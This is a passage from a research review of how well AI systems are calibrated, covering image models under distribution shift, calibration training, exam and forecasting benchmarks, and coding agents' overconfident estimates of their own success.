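A later study, *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues, 2023), reached a similar result with bigger changes in the pictures. Naganuma and colleagues took 100 models with 3 million to 600 million parameters, trained them further on some styles of picture, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, and tested them on another, such as paintings. ECE fell almost in a straight line with the logarithm of model size, and models that had first learned from more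 images also did better. But accuracy also rose with size, and the models were not matched on it, so some of the gain in calibration may be an effect of accuracy.

Results in *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) suggest that a good calibration score on unfamiliar pictures can also come from two errors that cancel out. Several newer models were underconfident on ordinary photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, which implies an average confidence of about 77% if it was underconfident throughout. On damaged pictures, the newer models became less accurate but their ECE improved. Unfamiliar pictures tend to raise a model's confidence relative to its accuracy, which here offset the models' initial underconfidence.

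Correcting the underconfidence removed that protection. Rescaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on ordinary photographs from 0.094 to 0.016, but the same kind of correction raised the ECE of EVA, another new model, by 0.034 on the most badly damaged pictures. Someone who compared the two versions of EVA only on ordinary photographs would have chosen the one that was worse calibrated on those pictures.

The newer models' advantage also disappeared on medical images. When Hekler and colleagues retrained them on pictures of skin lesions and then damaged the pictures, the models' calibration error rose as they made more mistakes, as it had in older models. Hekler and colleagues suspect that the earlier robustness came from training on huge numbers of similar photographs rather than from better design. If so, the damaged photographs in the earlier tests were more familiar to the models than they appeared.

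In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied calibration under realistic changes, such as a hospital using a different scanner. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. Models that started from a foundation model, a large network already trained on broad data, were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, on both familiar and unfamiliar images.

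Roschewitz and colleagues also found that rescaling a single model's confidence worked better when they included a few completely unrelated images, such as pictures of textures. This suggests that a system can learn some caution about unfamiliar cases from examples that look nothing like them. However, including the unrelated images often worsened calibration on familiar ones.

*Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2023) found that newer models were much more accurate under distribution shift but not better calibrated. The models label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They had learned from pictures of European cities, mostly in good weather, and were tested on scenes from India and scenes with fog, rain, snow or darkness.

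In bad weather and at night, the newer models' errors were about twice the best model's error on ordinary scenes, compared with about three times for older models. But calibration error for both old and new models was about 40 times the best model's on ordinary scenes. That multiple exaggerates the damage, because the baseline error must have been tiny. Still, there was no more reason to trust the newer models' confidence in these conditions than the older models'.

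The image studies therefore support a limited version of the view that capability improves calibration. Larger models with broader training often stay better calibrated when pictures change, and some lower their confidence. The benefit depends on the task and seems greatest when the new pictures resemble the model's training data. The models also chose from a fixed list of labels, so the studies varied how things looked but kept the question the same.

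### Training models to be calibrated

Developers need not wait for calibration to improve by itself, because they can reward it directly. This is what Finlay and colleagues did in the main part of their experiment. They gave the two Cohere models 30,000 maths problems with numerical answers, and rewarded them both for being right and for stating an accurate confidence. After each answer, the model stated the probability that it was correct and lost reward in proportion to the squared error, as under the Brier score. (It also stated a confidence before starting each problem.)

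The researchers then tested the models on new maths problems and on three sets of questions from outside the training: GPQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The two models almost always got SimpleQA's factual questions wrong. The table compares the results with those of the models rewarded only for right answers. The accuracy figures are for the models with calibration training.

| Test | 7B accuracy | 7B ECE, answers only | 7B ECE, with calibration training | 30B accuracy | 30B ECE, answers only | 30B ECE, with calibration training |
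|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New maths problems | 78.0% | 0.211 | 0.028 | 81.7% | 0.162 | 0.022 |
| GPQA | 38.2% | 0.609 | 0.093 | 58.0% | 0.400 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 63.0% | 0.317 | 0.082 | 57.0% | 0.418 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 5.0% | 0.789 | 0.296 | 4.9% | 0.942 | 0.399 |

(7B and 30B stand for 7 and 30 billion parameters.)

The self-assessment training transferred well to GPQA and fairly well to TriviaQA, even though it used only maths problems. Accuracy hardly changed, so it can't explain the improvement. This is a clearer success than the single calibration lesson the petroleum engineering students received.

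SimpleQA was much harder, and the models had apparently learned to lower their confidence on such strange questions, but not nearly enough. Judging from the accuracy and ECE, their average confidence after calibration training was probably about 35% for the smaller model and 45% for the larger one, while both were right about 5% of the time. Without that training, the larger model had claimed to be almost certain.

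The two models had almost identical accuracy on SimpleQA, so their ECEs are directly comparable. The larger model had the worse ECE, but size may not be the reason, because the models had different designs and the larger one came from a series built for programming.

Calibration on the training subject was also a poor guide to calibration elsewhere. In a variant of the experiment, Finlay and colleagues swapped the rewards for the earlier and final confidence. They rewarded the final confidence for matching how often the model solved the problem over several attempts, and the earlier confidence for matching whether the particular answer was right. On maths, the smaller model's ECE was 0.024, slightly better than the 0.028 from the original method. On SimpleQA it was 0.529, worse than the original method's 0.296.

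Both models are small by current standards. A larger model with calibration training on many subjects might do much better, because fewer questions would be unlike anything in its training. The SimpleQA results suggest that it could still be too confident on the questions that were.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written by experts in dozens of subjects, is one of the most widely used tests with calibration results for more capable models. Scale Labs, which publishes the results, asks each model to state its confidence and reports a root-mean-square calibration error. This is like ECE, except that it squares the gap in each group before averaging and takes the square root at the end, so large gaps count for more.

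The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives the scores Scale AI had published by 18 February 2026. The last column shows the calibration error each model would have had with 100% confidence in every answer, which is 100 minus its accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google DeepMind) | 45.9% | 50 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 34.4% | 46 | 66 |
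| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 31.6% | 49 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| GLM 4.5 (Z.ai) | 8.3% | 79 | 92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 5.7% | 83 | 94 |
| Mistral Medium 3 (Mistral AI) | 4.5% | 77 | 95 |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 4.4% | 80 | 96 |

More accurate models generally had lower calibration errors, but accuracy again explains much of the difference. Gemini, the most accurate model, had an accuracy 40 percentage points higher than Llama's, but its calibration error was only 33 points lower. Gemini's calibration error was barely better than if it had claimed to be certain of every answer.

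Claude and GPT-5 Pro limited their confidence more. Their calibration errors were about 20 points lower than those of a model that was always certain. Claude also had a lower error than Gemini even though Claude answered fewer questions correctly, so accuracy can't explain the difference between them.

The exam may make models look more overconfident than they are. Its makers picked questions that leading models of the time had got wrong, which tends to select many questions that seem easier than they are. Some of the official answers may also be wrong, and a model that confidently gave the right answer to one of those questions would count as overconfident. The research organisation FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and the exam's team partly replicated its findings.

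The models in the table were among the most capable available in early 2026, and they were still far too confident on questions at the edge of their knowledge. Claude, which had the lowest calibration error of the eight, may have been as much as 80% confident on average while getting only about a third of the questions right. Newer models have since replaced these eight and may be better calibrated.

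## How well AI systems forecast events unlike those in their data

The best AI forecasting systems now do about as well as top human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. Nobody knows the answers when the systems make their forecasts, so these questions test judgement about the unknown better than an exam does. But most of the questions have close precedents. When researchers asked language models about quantities that grow faster and faster and then fall, more capable models made worse long-range forecasts than less capable ones.

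### Likely parity with superforecasters

Results from ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters, support the optimistic case. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, built by Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several language models. Chance could easily explain the difference in accuracy between it and the superforecasters (p = 0.41).

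Each round of ForecastBench has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from records of share prices, economic statistics, armed conflicts and so on. The rest are "market" questions about world events, taken from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. Entrants see the site's probability, or "price", for each market question.

Entrants answer different questions at different times, so raw Brier scores would favour whoever got the easy ones. On market questions, as Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, explains, the benchmark subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts are due. If the market says 80%, an entrant says 90% and the event happens, the entrant's adjusted score is 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03. The average adjusted score then becomes a number out of 100:

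Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(average adjusted score + average Brier score of the market))

A forecaster who always answers 50% gets an index of 50, and a perfect forecaster gets about 100. In August 2026 the market's average Brier score was 0.0769. The superforecasters' adjusted score of −0.0173 gave them an index of 75.6, and Cassi's adjusted score of −0.0220 gave it 76.6. An entrant's overall result is the average of its indexes on the two kinds of question.

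Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, although they normally work in teams and revise their numbers as news arrives. The AI systems have kept improving since then. The company's Warren Hatch adds, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, that the newer systems have not answered any of the questions the superforecasters answered. The comparison therefore depends on the adjustment for question difficulty.

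In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment also doubts that the market questions test judgement about novel events. Some are easy to approach with a database, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A system can also do well by repeating the market price. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

Dominus checked how much entrants add to the market prices. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the unchanged price would have, and none did reliably better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the price. The superforecasters also saw the prices, so the AI systems gain no unfair advantage by copying them. But parity between the two may mean only that both add a little to what traders already know. ForecastBench's own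 plain language models scored 51.5 on market questions without the price, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. The top systems do far more research than these plain models, and might also do far better without a price.

The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Until it publishes the results, the claim of parity rests on human forecasts from 2024.

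### Contests on the same questions

In other contests, people and machines answer the same questions at the same time. Entrants in the seasonal Metaculus Cup forecast about fifty events over four months, and those who stay closest to the right answer for longest win the most points. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won for the first time, and others came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to an *Economist* report reprinted in the Hindustan Times. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would infect at least five people who had not been on a particular ship. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in July, Metaculus's forecasters had given a bot a 15% chance of winning.

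With only fifty questions, luck can greatly affect the results, and the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Metaculus runs a tougher comparison between a team of its ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. It hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. The bot team trailed by 20.0 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.3 in spring 2026, on a scale where 0 means the teams did equally well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points by summer, which is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

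Hatch objects that these professionals are not Good Judgment's superforecasters. They are still very good forecasters, and the shared questions remove the main weakness of the ForecastBench comparison. Together, the contests are strong evidence that AI systems have caught up with skilled people on short-range questions, but weaker evidence about calibration, because knowing more also improves these scores.

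Robert de Neufville, who works with the forecasting company Preseen, writes in Telling the Future that an AI system can do a week's worth of his research in half an hour. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. He thinks its main advantage is that it can base almost every part of a forecast on past frequencies and detailed analysis. That advantage should shrink for events with few precedents.

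### Scoring a whole range of outcomes

A yes-or-no forecast covers only whether a quantity will pass some limit, but many decisions also depend on how far past it the quantity might go. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) therefore asked language models for five numbers per forecast. For the number of measles cases in 20 weeks' time, for example, a model gives a figure with an estimated 10% chance of being too high, then figures for 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. If the model is calibrated, outcomes will fall below its 90% figures nine times in ten.

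Merrill and colleagues joined the five points with straight lines to get a full forecast, and scored it with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

F(z) is the stated probability that the quantity will be z or less, and y is its actual value. The term 1[z ≥ y] is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. At each value of z, the squared term is the Brier score for the question "Will the quantity be z or less?" The integral adds up those scores over every possible z, and a lower total is better.

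Suppose Fay and Gus forecast the number of cases in an epidemic. Fay gives a 70% chance to 500 cases and a 30% chance to 5,000. Gus gives an 80% chance to 500 and a 20% chance to 1,000,000. The outcome is 500 cases.

| | Brier score for "More than 2,000 cases?" | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Fay | 0.09 | 405 |
| Gus | 0.04 | 39,980 |

Gus scores better on the yes-or-no question because he put less probability on a large epidemic. His CRPS is about a hundred times worse because every number between 500 and a million adds 0.04 to his score, while Fay's score rises by 0.09 for every number between 500 and 5,000. A Brier score cannot exceed 1, even if the top of the range is implausibly high.

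### Growth that breaks

Merrill and colleagues first found the problem in Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build empires. They had AI players compete, stopped each game partway through, and gave language models a long report on the state of the game. The models forecast each empire's treasury, territory, population, cities, technologies and overall score at seven time horizons. Since the games were newly generated, no model could have seen the outcomes in training.

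The 28 models ranged from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6. For each horizon, Merrill and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the models' general capability, measured by an index of standard tests, and their forecast accuracy. A correlation of +1 would mean that the more capable model always did better, and −1 that it always did worse. The correlation was +0.67 at the shortest horizon and −0.42 at the longest.

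The reversal appeared in all four quantities that often fall during a game, such as the treasury, which fell more than 40% from its peak in 91% of games. It did not appear in the number of technologies, which can't fall, or in the overall score. More capable models raised the top of their forecast ranges to follow the growth so far but left the bottom where it was, so the top was far too high when the growth ended.

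A game has many moving parts, so Merrill and colleagues tested this explanation on simulated epidemics. In each of 50 series, infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure cut transmission. The models saw 60 days of the rise as plain numbers, with no mention of disease, and forecast up to 210 days ahead. The correlation was −0.62. In a comparison set, the numbers rose in a straight line and then dropped suddenly, and there it was +0.61. (One appendix says the comparison set showed no correlation, which conflicts with the main result, but in neither version do more capable models do worse.)

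The shape of the growth matters so much because of compounding. A quantity that rises by 10% a day is about 490 million times larger after 210 days, so a model that extrapolates the trend can be wrong by an enormous factor. Extrapolating a linear trend leads to a much smaller error.

The pattern also appeared in most of the historical records they tried.

| Data | Rank correlation of capability with accuracy |
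|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US metropolitan areas, 36 months after December 2005 | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 |
| US measles cases before the vaccine, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| US measles cases before the vaccine, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| Recent US influenza seasons | +0.14 |

Merrill and colleagues predicted that influenza would show the reversal only if disease data in general caused it. The influenza result was indistinguishable from zero. They suggest that flu doesn't grow explosively enough to produce the reversal, since even the most explosive historical flu epidemics they tested had a median overshoot of only about three times.

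Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because they knew growth had ended in each. If the data had included more booms that continued, bold extrapolation would sometimes have been accurate, so these results can't show how often models would fail in ordinary use. The measles data are better evidence because they cover 1,339 seasons in individual states and territories between 1928 and 1962, which the researchers did not select for severity.

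Capability combines many things, including model size and post-training. A comparison of four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 or 405 billion parameters and with or without post-training, separated the effects of these two on forecasts of simulated epidemics. Each model continued the series of numbers ten times instead of giving five figures. Both greater size and post-training made the forecasts worse at 210 days. Post-training multiplied the error by at least ten in 41% of series for the smaller model and 63% for the larger. It never increased the error that much on series that rose steadily without a crash.

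### Better calibration with worse scores

More capable models were less overconfident by one measure, although the preceding results look like evidence that capability harms calibration. Outcomes should fall below a model's 90th-percentile forecasts 90% of the time. At the longest horizon in the game, for the quantities that can fall, they did so only 61% of the time on average, and for measles at 16 weeks, only 21% of the time. The tops of the ranges were usually too low, but more capable models gave wider ranges and came closer to the right frequency (rank correlations of +0.53 and +0.54).

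Merrill and colleagues explain that raising the top of the range helps in the rare cases where the outcome reaches it, but does more harm in the many ordinary cases where it doesn't. This explanation fits the game better than measles, where outcomes exceeded the average model's 90% figure 79% of the time. A few very large overestimates probably caused most of the error on measles. Several capable models had average errors above 100,000 cases, while the best models averaged about 400.

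A more capable model's forecast range may contain the outcome more often and still lead to worse losses, because the number of misses doesn't measure how large they are. Which model is safer to rely on depends on whether a very large miss does more harm than a small one.

Yes-or-no scores don't show these losses, for the same reason that Gus beat Fay. On the game's yes-or-no questions, more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.45. Merrill and colleagues also turned the five-figure forecasts into yes-or-no forecasts by calculating how much probability each put above the typical outcome. For the quantities that can fall, the same forecasts gave a correlation of −0.51 under CRPS and +0.50 under the Brier score. ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions, so its results could not have shown the problem. The institute, where all three researchers work, planned to add questions about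 ranges in autumn 2026.

### Knowledge that models have but don't use

A model given only the numbers in a COVID-19 series can't take into account that epidemics end. When Merrill and colleagues added the country and start date of each series, the correlation between capability and performance went from −0.49 to +0.39, so more capable models now did better. This may reflect good judgement about epidemics, but the models may also have memorized what happened in those countries, which wouldn't help with a new disease.

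Naming the subject also helped with house prices and, to some extent, with measles and the simulated epidemics. For measles, saying that the numbers came from a communicable disease was enough, without giving its name, the place or the year. The correlation shrank from −0.50 to −0.08 at 20 weeks, but only from −0.49 to −0.39 at 12 weeks. General advice that the trend might or might not continue helped little with COVID-19 or hyperinflation.

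Naming the country and period made no difference to hyperinflation forecasts. Models correctly described the inflation crisis in answer to 46 of 48 direct questions, so a lack of knowledge can't explain this. When forecasting 1980s Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise them, but it still followed the trend and gave a middle estimate about seven million times too high.

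People often suggest that a reasoner facing an unfamiliar problem should think of ways its model could be wrong. In this case, Claude thought of the way its model was actually wrong but gave that possibility too little weight.

The tested models worked under worse conditions than the winners of forecasting contests, because they did no research and most forecast the historical series with little or no reasoning. Longer reasoning may not help much, since turning it on for three of the most capable models barely changed their long-range measles errors. Research might help more. In Metaculus's spring 2026 contest, the bots outscored the professionals by 3.5 points on questions with numerical answers, but there were only 21 such questions, and nothing suggests that many involved explosive growth.

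### Forecasting scientific advances

Scientific discoveries are new by definition, so they seem a good test of forecasting without close precedents. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests six models on questions based on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. Its main results cover advances published after each model's training data ended.

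GPT-5.4 was right 79.2% of the time when choosing which of four technical approaches would lead to an advance, compared with 25% for guessing. But when asked whether a particular advance would happen by a given date, it was right only 49.1% of the time. None of the six models exceeded 52.6% on these questions, and always answering "no" would have scored 57.0%. Wu and colleagues also found substantial overconfidence.

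One question was whether, by December 2025, researchers would show that a certain kind of opioid compound strengthens pain relief in mice without increasing side effects. They did, but GPT-5.4 had answered "no", partly because such a specific finding seemed unlikely. It answered "yes" to an altered version of the question in which the compounds did not strengthen pain relief. Its knowledge made both results seem plausible but was not enough to identify the true one.

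GPT-5.4 scored about 50.3% on advances published before its training data ended, hardly better than on later ones. The questions may therefore mainly test whether a model can tell a real finding from a slightly altered one, rather than whether it can forecast. Experts might find that hard too. Even so, the models were overconfident, because a model that scores near chance on these questions should give probabilities near 50% and they did not.

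Models also predicted that advances would come later than they did, by an average of 9.5 months for GPT-5.4. Part of this error comes from the choice of questions, because every date question was about an advance that had happened by March 2026. A forecaster who correctly thinks that ten advances will arrive at various times over the next decade will look too pessimistic if a researcher checks only the ones that have already arrived.

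When Wu and colleagues let models search for information published before their cutoff dates, the forecasts improved but remained poor. The models therefore did badly partly because they lacked knowledge and partly because they failed to turn what they knew into a forecast, as with hyperinflation.

### How far tournament skill should carry

*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander's November 2026 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, examines how quickly AI systems' forecasts get worse as questions become less like those in tournaments. Alexander starts with conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander interviewed expected gradual improvement and thought the systems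 were still behind top superforecasters.

Causal questions are even harder. If the Democrats win because the economy is already in trouble, a bad economy may follow their victory even though the victory didn't cause it. Anyone deciding whether to act needs to know what the action would cause, not just what would follow it. One approach is to forecast every combination of the relevant conditions and compare cases that differ only in the action. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person but manageable for an AI system. The method works only if the forecaster has thought of the conditions that matter.

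History happens only once, so nobody can check most causal forecasts. Researchers at the institute are using the game Freeciv because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to see the true effect of the change. The game is simpler than the world, but it could show how much less accurate a system is on causal questions than on ordinary ones.

Strong forecasters have underestimated AI progress for several years. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, that year. AI solved one by November. The trend line in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* was also too slow. It projected that AI would match superforecasters in May 2027, though its margin of error began in April 2026. These errors may all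 come from one underestimate of AI progress, like the superforecasters' four surprises in 2025, or the usual method of starting from past rates may suit this subject badly. According to the institute's experts, telling an AI system to assume fast progress doesn't solve the problem, because the system raises all of its estimates without working out what would follow.

Long-range forecasts are the hardest to check because AI systems are too new to have a long track record. Alexander suggests training a model without any knowledge of recent decades and asking it to predict them. Researchers could then check many forecasts at once, but only if no hint of the outcomes reached the model. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, treats similar tests on past events as unreliable because such leaks are common.

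In July, Alexander asked two commercial systems how likely the US and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. One estimated 1% and the other 2.2%. He set the answers aside because he thought the question was unlike those the systems had forecast well, but admitted that this was also the first time their answers had seriously challenged his views. The agreement between the two estimates is weak evidence that they are accurate, since the systems probably use similar language models and sources.

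## Whether AI systems can predict their own success

AI systems tend to be overconfident about their success at a task, both before they start and after they finish. Within the model families researchers have compared, more capable models were sometimes less overconfident, but often they were not.

In-advance confidence is the probability of success that an AI system states before it starts a task. Of the things researchers can measure repeatedly, it is the closest to an AI judging its own plan. The system has no answer to inspect yet, as it would when rating its response to an exam question, so it has to estimate both how hard the task is and how able it is. Forecasting the price of oil, by contrast, requires knowledge of the world but not of the system's own abilities. In-advance confidence matters most when failure would have serious consequences, because the system then has to decide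 whether to attempt the task at all.

Most of the evidence comes from programming, where automatic tests quickly show whether a program works. Nobody is trying to make the program fail, so its success is easier to judge than that of a plan other people would resist.

### Estimates before starting

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut showed 1,140 short Python tasks to models from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. They asked each model how likely it was to solve each task in one attempt, and warned it that a later failure would have very serious consequences. Separately, they had the models attempt the tasks.

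Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve, but most predicted better than chance which ones they would solve. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident than the less capable ones, and their AUROC, which measures how well predictions separate solved tasks from unsolved ones, also seemed to be higher. The Llama and GPT models showed no trend with capability in either overconfidence or AUROC.

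The fall in overconfidence alone is weak evidence that Claude models had learned to judge themselves, because solving more tasks would reduce overconfidence even if their estimates stayed the same. The rise in AUROC is more convincing, but most Claude models were still worse than several Llama and GPT models at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, so part of the improvement was catching up.

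The models had to estimate their chances of success without reasoning first, because a reasoning model could have solved the whole task before stating its confidence. However, reasoning might also have helped a capable model judge its chances. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now well behind the best models.

A model's actions can also reflect a prediction of its own success. In *Search2Skill* (Ye, Lan and colleagues, 2026), four of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 8 to 235 billion parameters, could either answer science questions directly or search for missing knowledge. They searched 27 to 36 percentage points more often on questions they went on to get wrong than on those they got right. Their searches evidently predicted failure to some extent, although they may have reflected how hard a question looked rather than any detection of gaps in the models'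 knowledge.

### Contracts that cost money to fail

Barkan and colleagues next offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for one Python task. The model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. The model could see all its earlier contracts and their results.

The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do half of them. If a model accepts a share s of the tasks it can do and a share f of the tasks it can't,

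expected profit per contract = 0.5 × (s − f)

A model that accepts every contract earns nothing on average, and so does one that declines them all. A model that predicted its results perfectly would earn 50 cents per contract.

Over 512 sequences of contracts, GPT-4.1's estimates hardly changed with experience, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 began by accepting too many contracts, but by the fifth it was accepting about half, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn much more. More capable models tended to learn better from experience, though Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. No model fully corrected itself, and every model's average estimate was still above 50% on the ninth contract.

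The profitable models had mostly become more cautious, and were only slightly better at distinguishing tasks they could do from tasks they couldn't. Suppose a model estimates a 95% chance of success for 70% of the tasks it can do and 30% of the tasks it can't, and an 80% chance for all the others. If it accepts any contract above 50%, it takes them all and earns nothing. If it accepts only those above 90%, it earns 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3), or 20 cents per contract offered. Its estimates are still just as inflated, but the higher threshold rejects more of the tasks it can't do than of the tasks it can.

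An overconfident system can therefore choose well if it discounts its own estimates by the right amount. It needs feedback to learn that amount, and these models had a lot of help. Their instructions described accepting a contract and failing as a sign of overconfidence and a reason to be more careful, and the contracts were all of one kind. However, a model that declined a contract got no feedback on whether it would have succeeded, so it had no direct way to detect that it had become too cautious.

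Barkan and colleagues also tested whether the models' decisions fitted their stated estimates. For each model they looked for a threshold, a stated chance above which it accepted and below which it declined, and let the threshold vary with the money the model had won or lost so far. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all of the decisions. At the threshold p, accepting and declining are equally attractive, so

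p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

where u(w) is the value the model places on having w dollars. For example, if a model that has won nothing so far accepts only above 75%, losing a dollar matters three times as much to it as gaining one. Every model was averse to risk in this sense.

Barkan and colleagues concluded that the models' choices were roughly rational but turned out badly because the estimates behind them were too high. The test was lenient, though, since models could fail it only by applying their thresholds inconsistently. Any threshold between 0% and 100% implies a preference for more money over less. A model that accepts only when its stated chance of success is above 75% may be risk-averse, or it may act as if "75%" meant an even chance. In the second case, its choices are better calibrated than its stated estimates.

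A model can learn to turn down a task even if it can't get better at it, so caution may be easier to learn than skill. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported little evidence that models improve at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly.

### Confidence during and after long tasks

For longer tasks, Barkan and colleagues used 499 problems from SWE-bench Verified, in which an AI agent has to fix a fault in a large program. The agents could take up to 70 actions, such as running a command, and estimated their chance of success after each one.

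Most models' estimates did not improve as the agents got to know the problem, although the researchers had expected them to. All of the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first helped separate successes from failures. But it also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail, and by the later steps it separated the two less well than at the start. Perhaps the models treated each completed step as a sign of progress even when their approach was wrong. Several Sonnet models again became much better at telling successes from failures when the researchers asked them to reflect on their finished work. The OpenAI models mostly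 got better at telling the two apart as they worked.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested newer models on harder problems. They randomly chose 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the average fix changes 107 lines across about four files. One agent wrote each fix, and a separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success, once before the work began and again after seeing the finished fix. The estimating agent could read the program's code but not run tests. In another version, the researchers told it to look for bugs in the finished fix before estimating.

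| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Overconfidence before the work (percentage points) | 35 | 77 | 37 |
| Overconfidence after the work | 39 | 55 | 34 |
| Overconfidence after looking for bugs | 26 | 40 | 20 |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

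After seeing the finished fixes, the agents gave them an average 61% to 77% chance of success, depending on the model. Before the work began, Gemini's estimates averaged 99%. Overestimates were much more common than underestimates. Across all the methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

All three models distinguished successes from failures slightly better before the work than after it, even though they had less information. With only 100 tasks, each of these differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix distracts the agent from how hard the task is. In one case, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the fix depended on knowing the exact name of a browser setting. After the agent saw code that looked sensible, its estimate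 rose to 82%, but the fix failed.

Strictly, these agents were judging the work of a copy of themselves. But the agents in Barkan and colleagues' experiment rated their own work and were also overconfident, so the use of a separate agent can't fully explain the overconfidence.

### Lower estimates and better judgement

Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. This could happen because the agent lowers every estimate, or because it gets better at telling good work from bad. Suppose three of ten finished programs work, and a reviewer gives each one an 80% chance of working. The table compares this reviewer with two others.

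| Estimates | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for every program | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 30% for every program | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 80% for the three that work and 10% for the seven that don't | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.019 |

The reviewer who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone choose a program. The last reviewer is far more useful, despite having a worse expected calibration error (ECE).

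To find out which of these changes had occurred, Kaddour and colleagues compared how much the search for bugs lowered the estimates for successful and failed fixes. GPT's estimates fell by 11 percentage points for successful fixes and 12 for failed ones, so it had become more pessimistic without getting better at identifying bad fixes. Applying a standard statistical correction to its ordinary estimates produced far better calibration than the search for bugs (an ECE of 0.01 compared with 0.30). But this correction requires knowing how similar tasks turned out.

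Claude's estimates fell by 8 points for successful fixes and 16 for failed ones, and Gemini's fell by 5 and 18. The search for bugs seems to have helped these two models distinguish good fixes from bad ones, though neither difference was statistically significant. In one example, an ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a small fix that added a field to a list but ultimately failed. A reviewer told to look for bugs gave it 25%, after noticing that another part of the program would still leave the field out.

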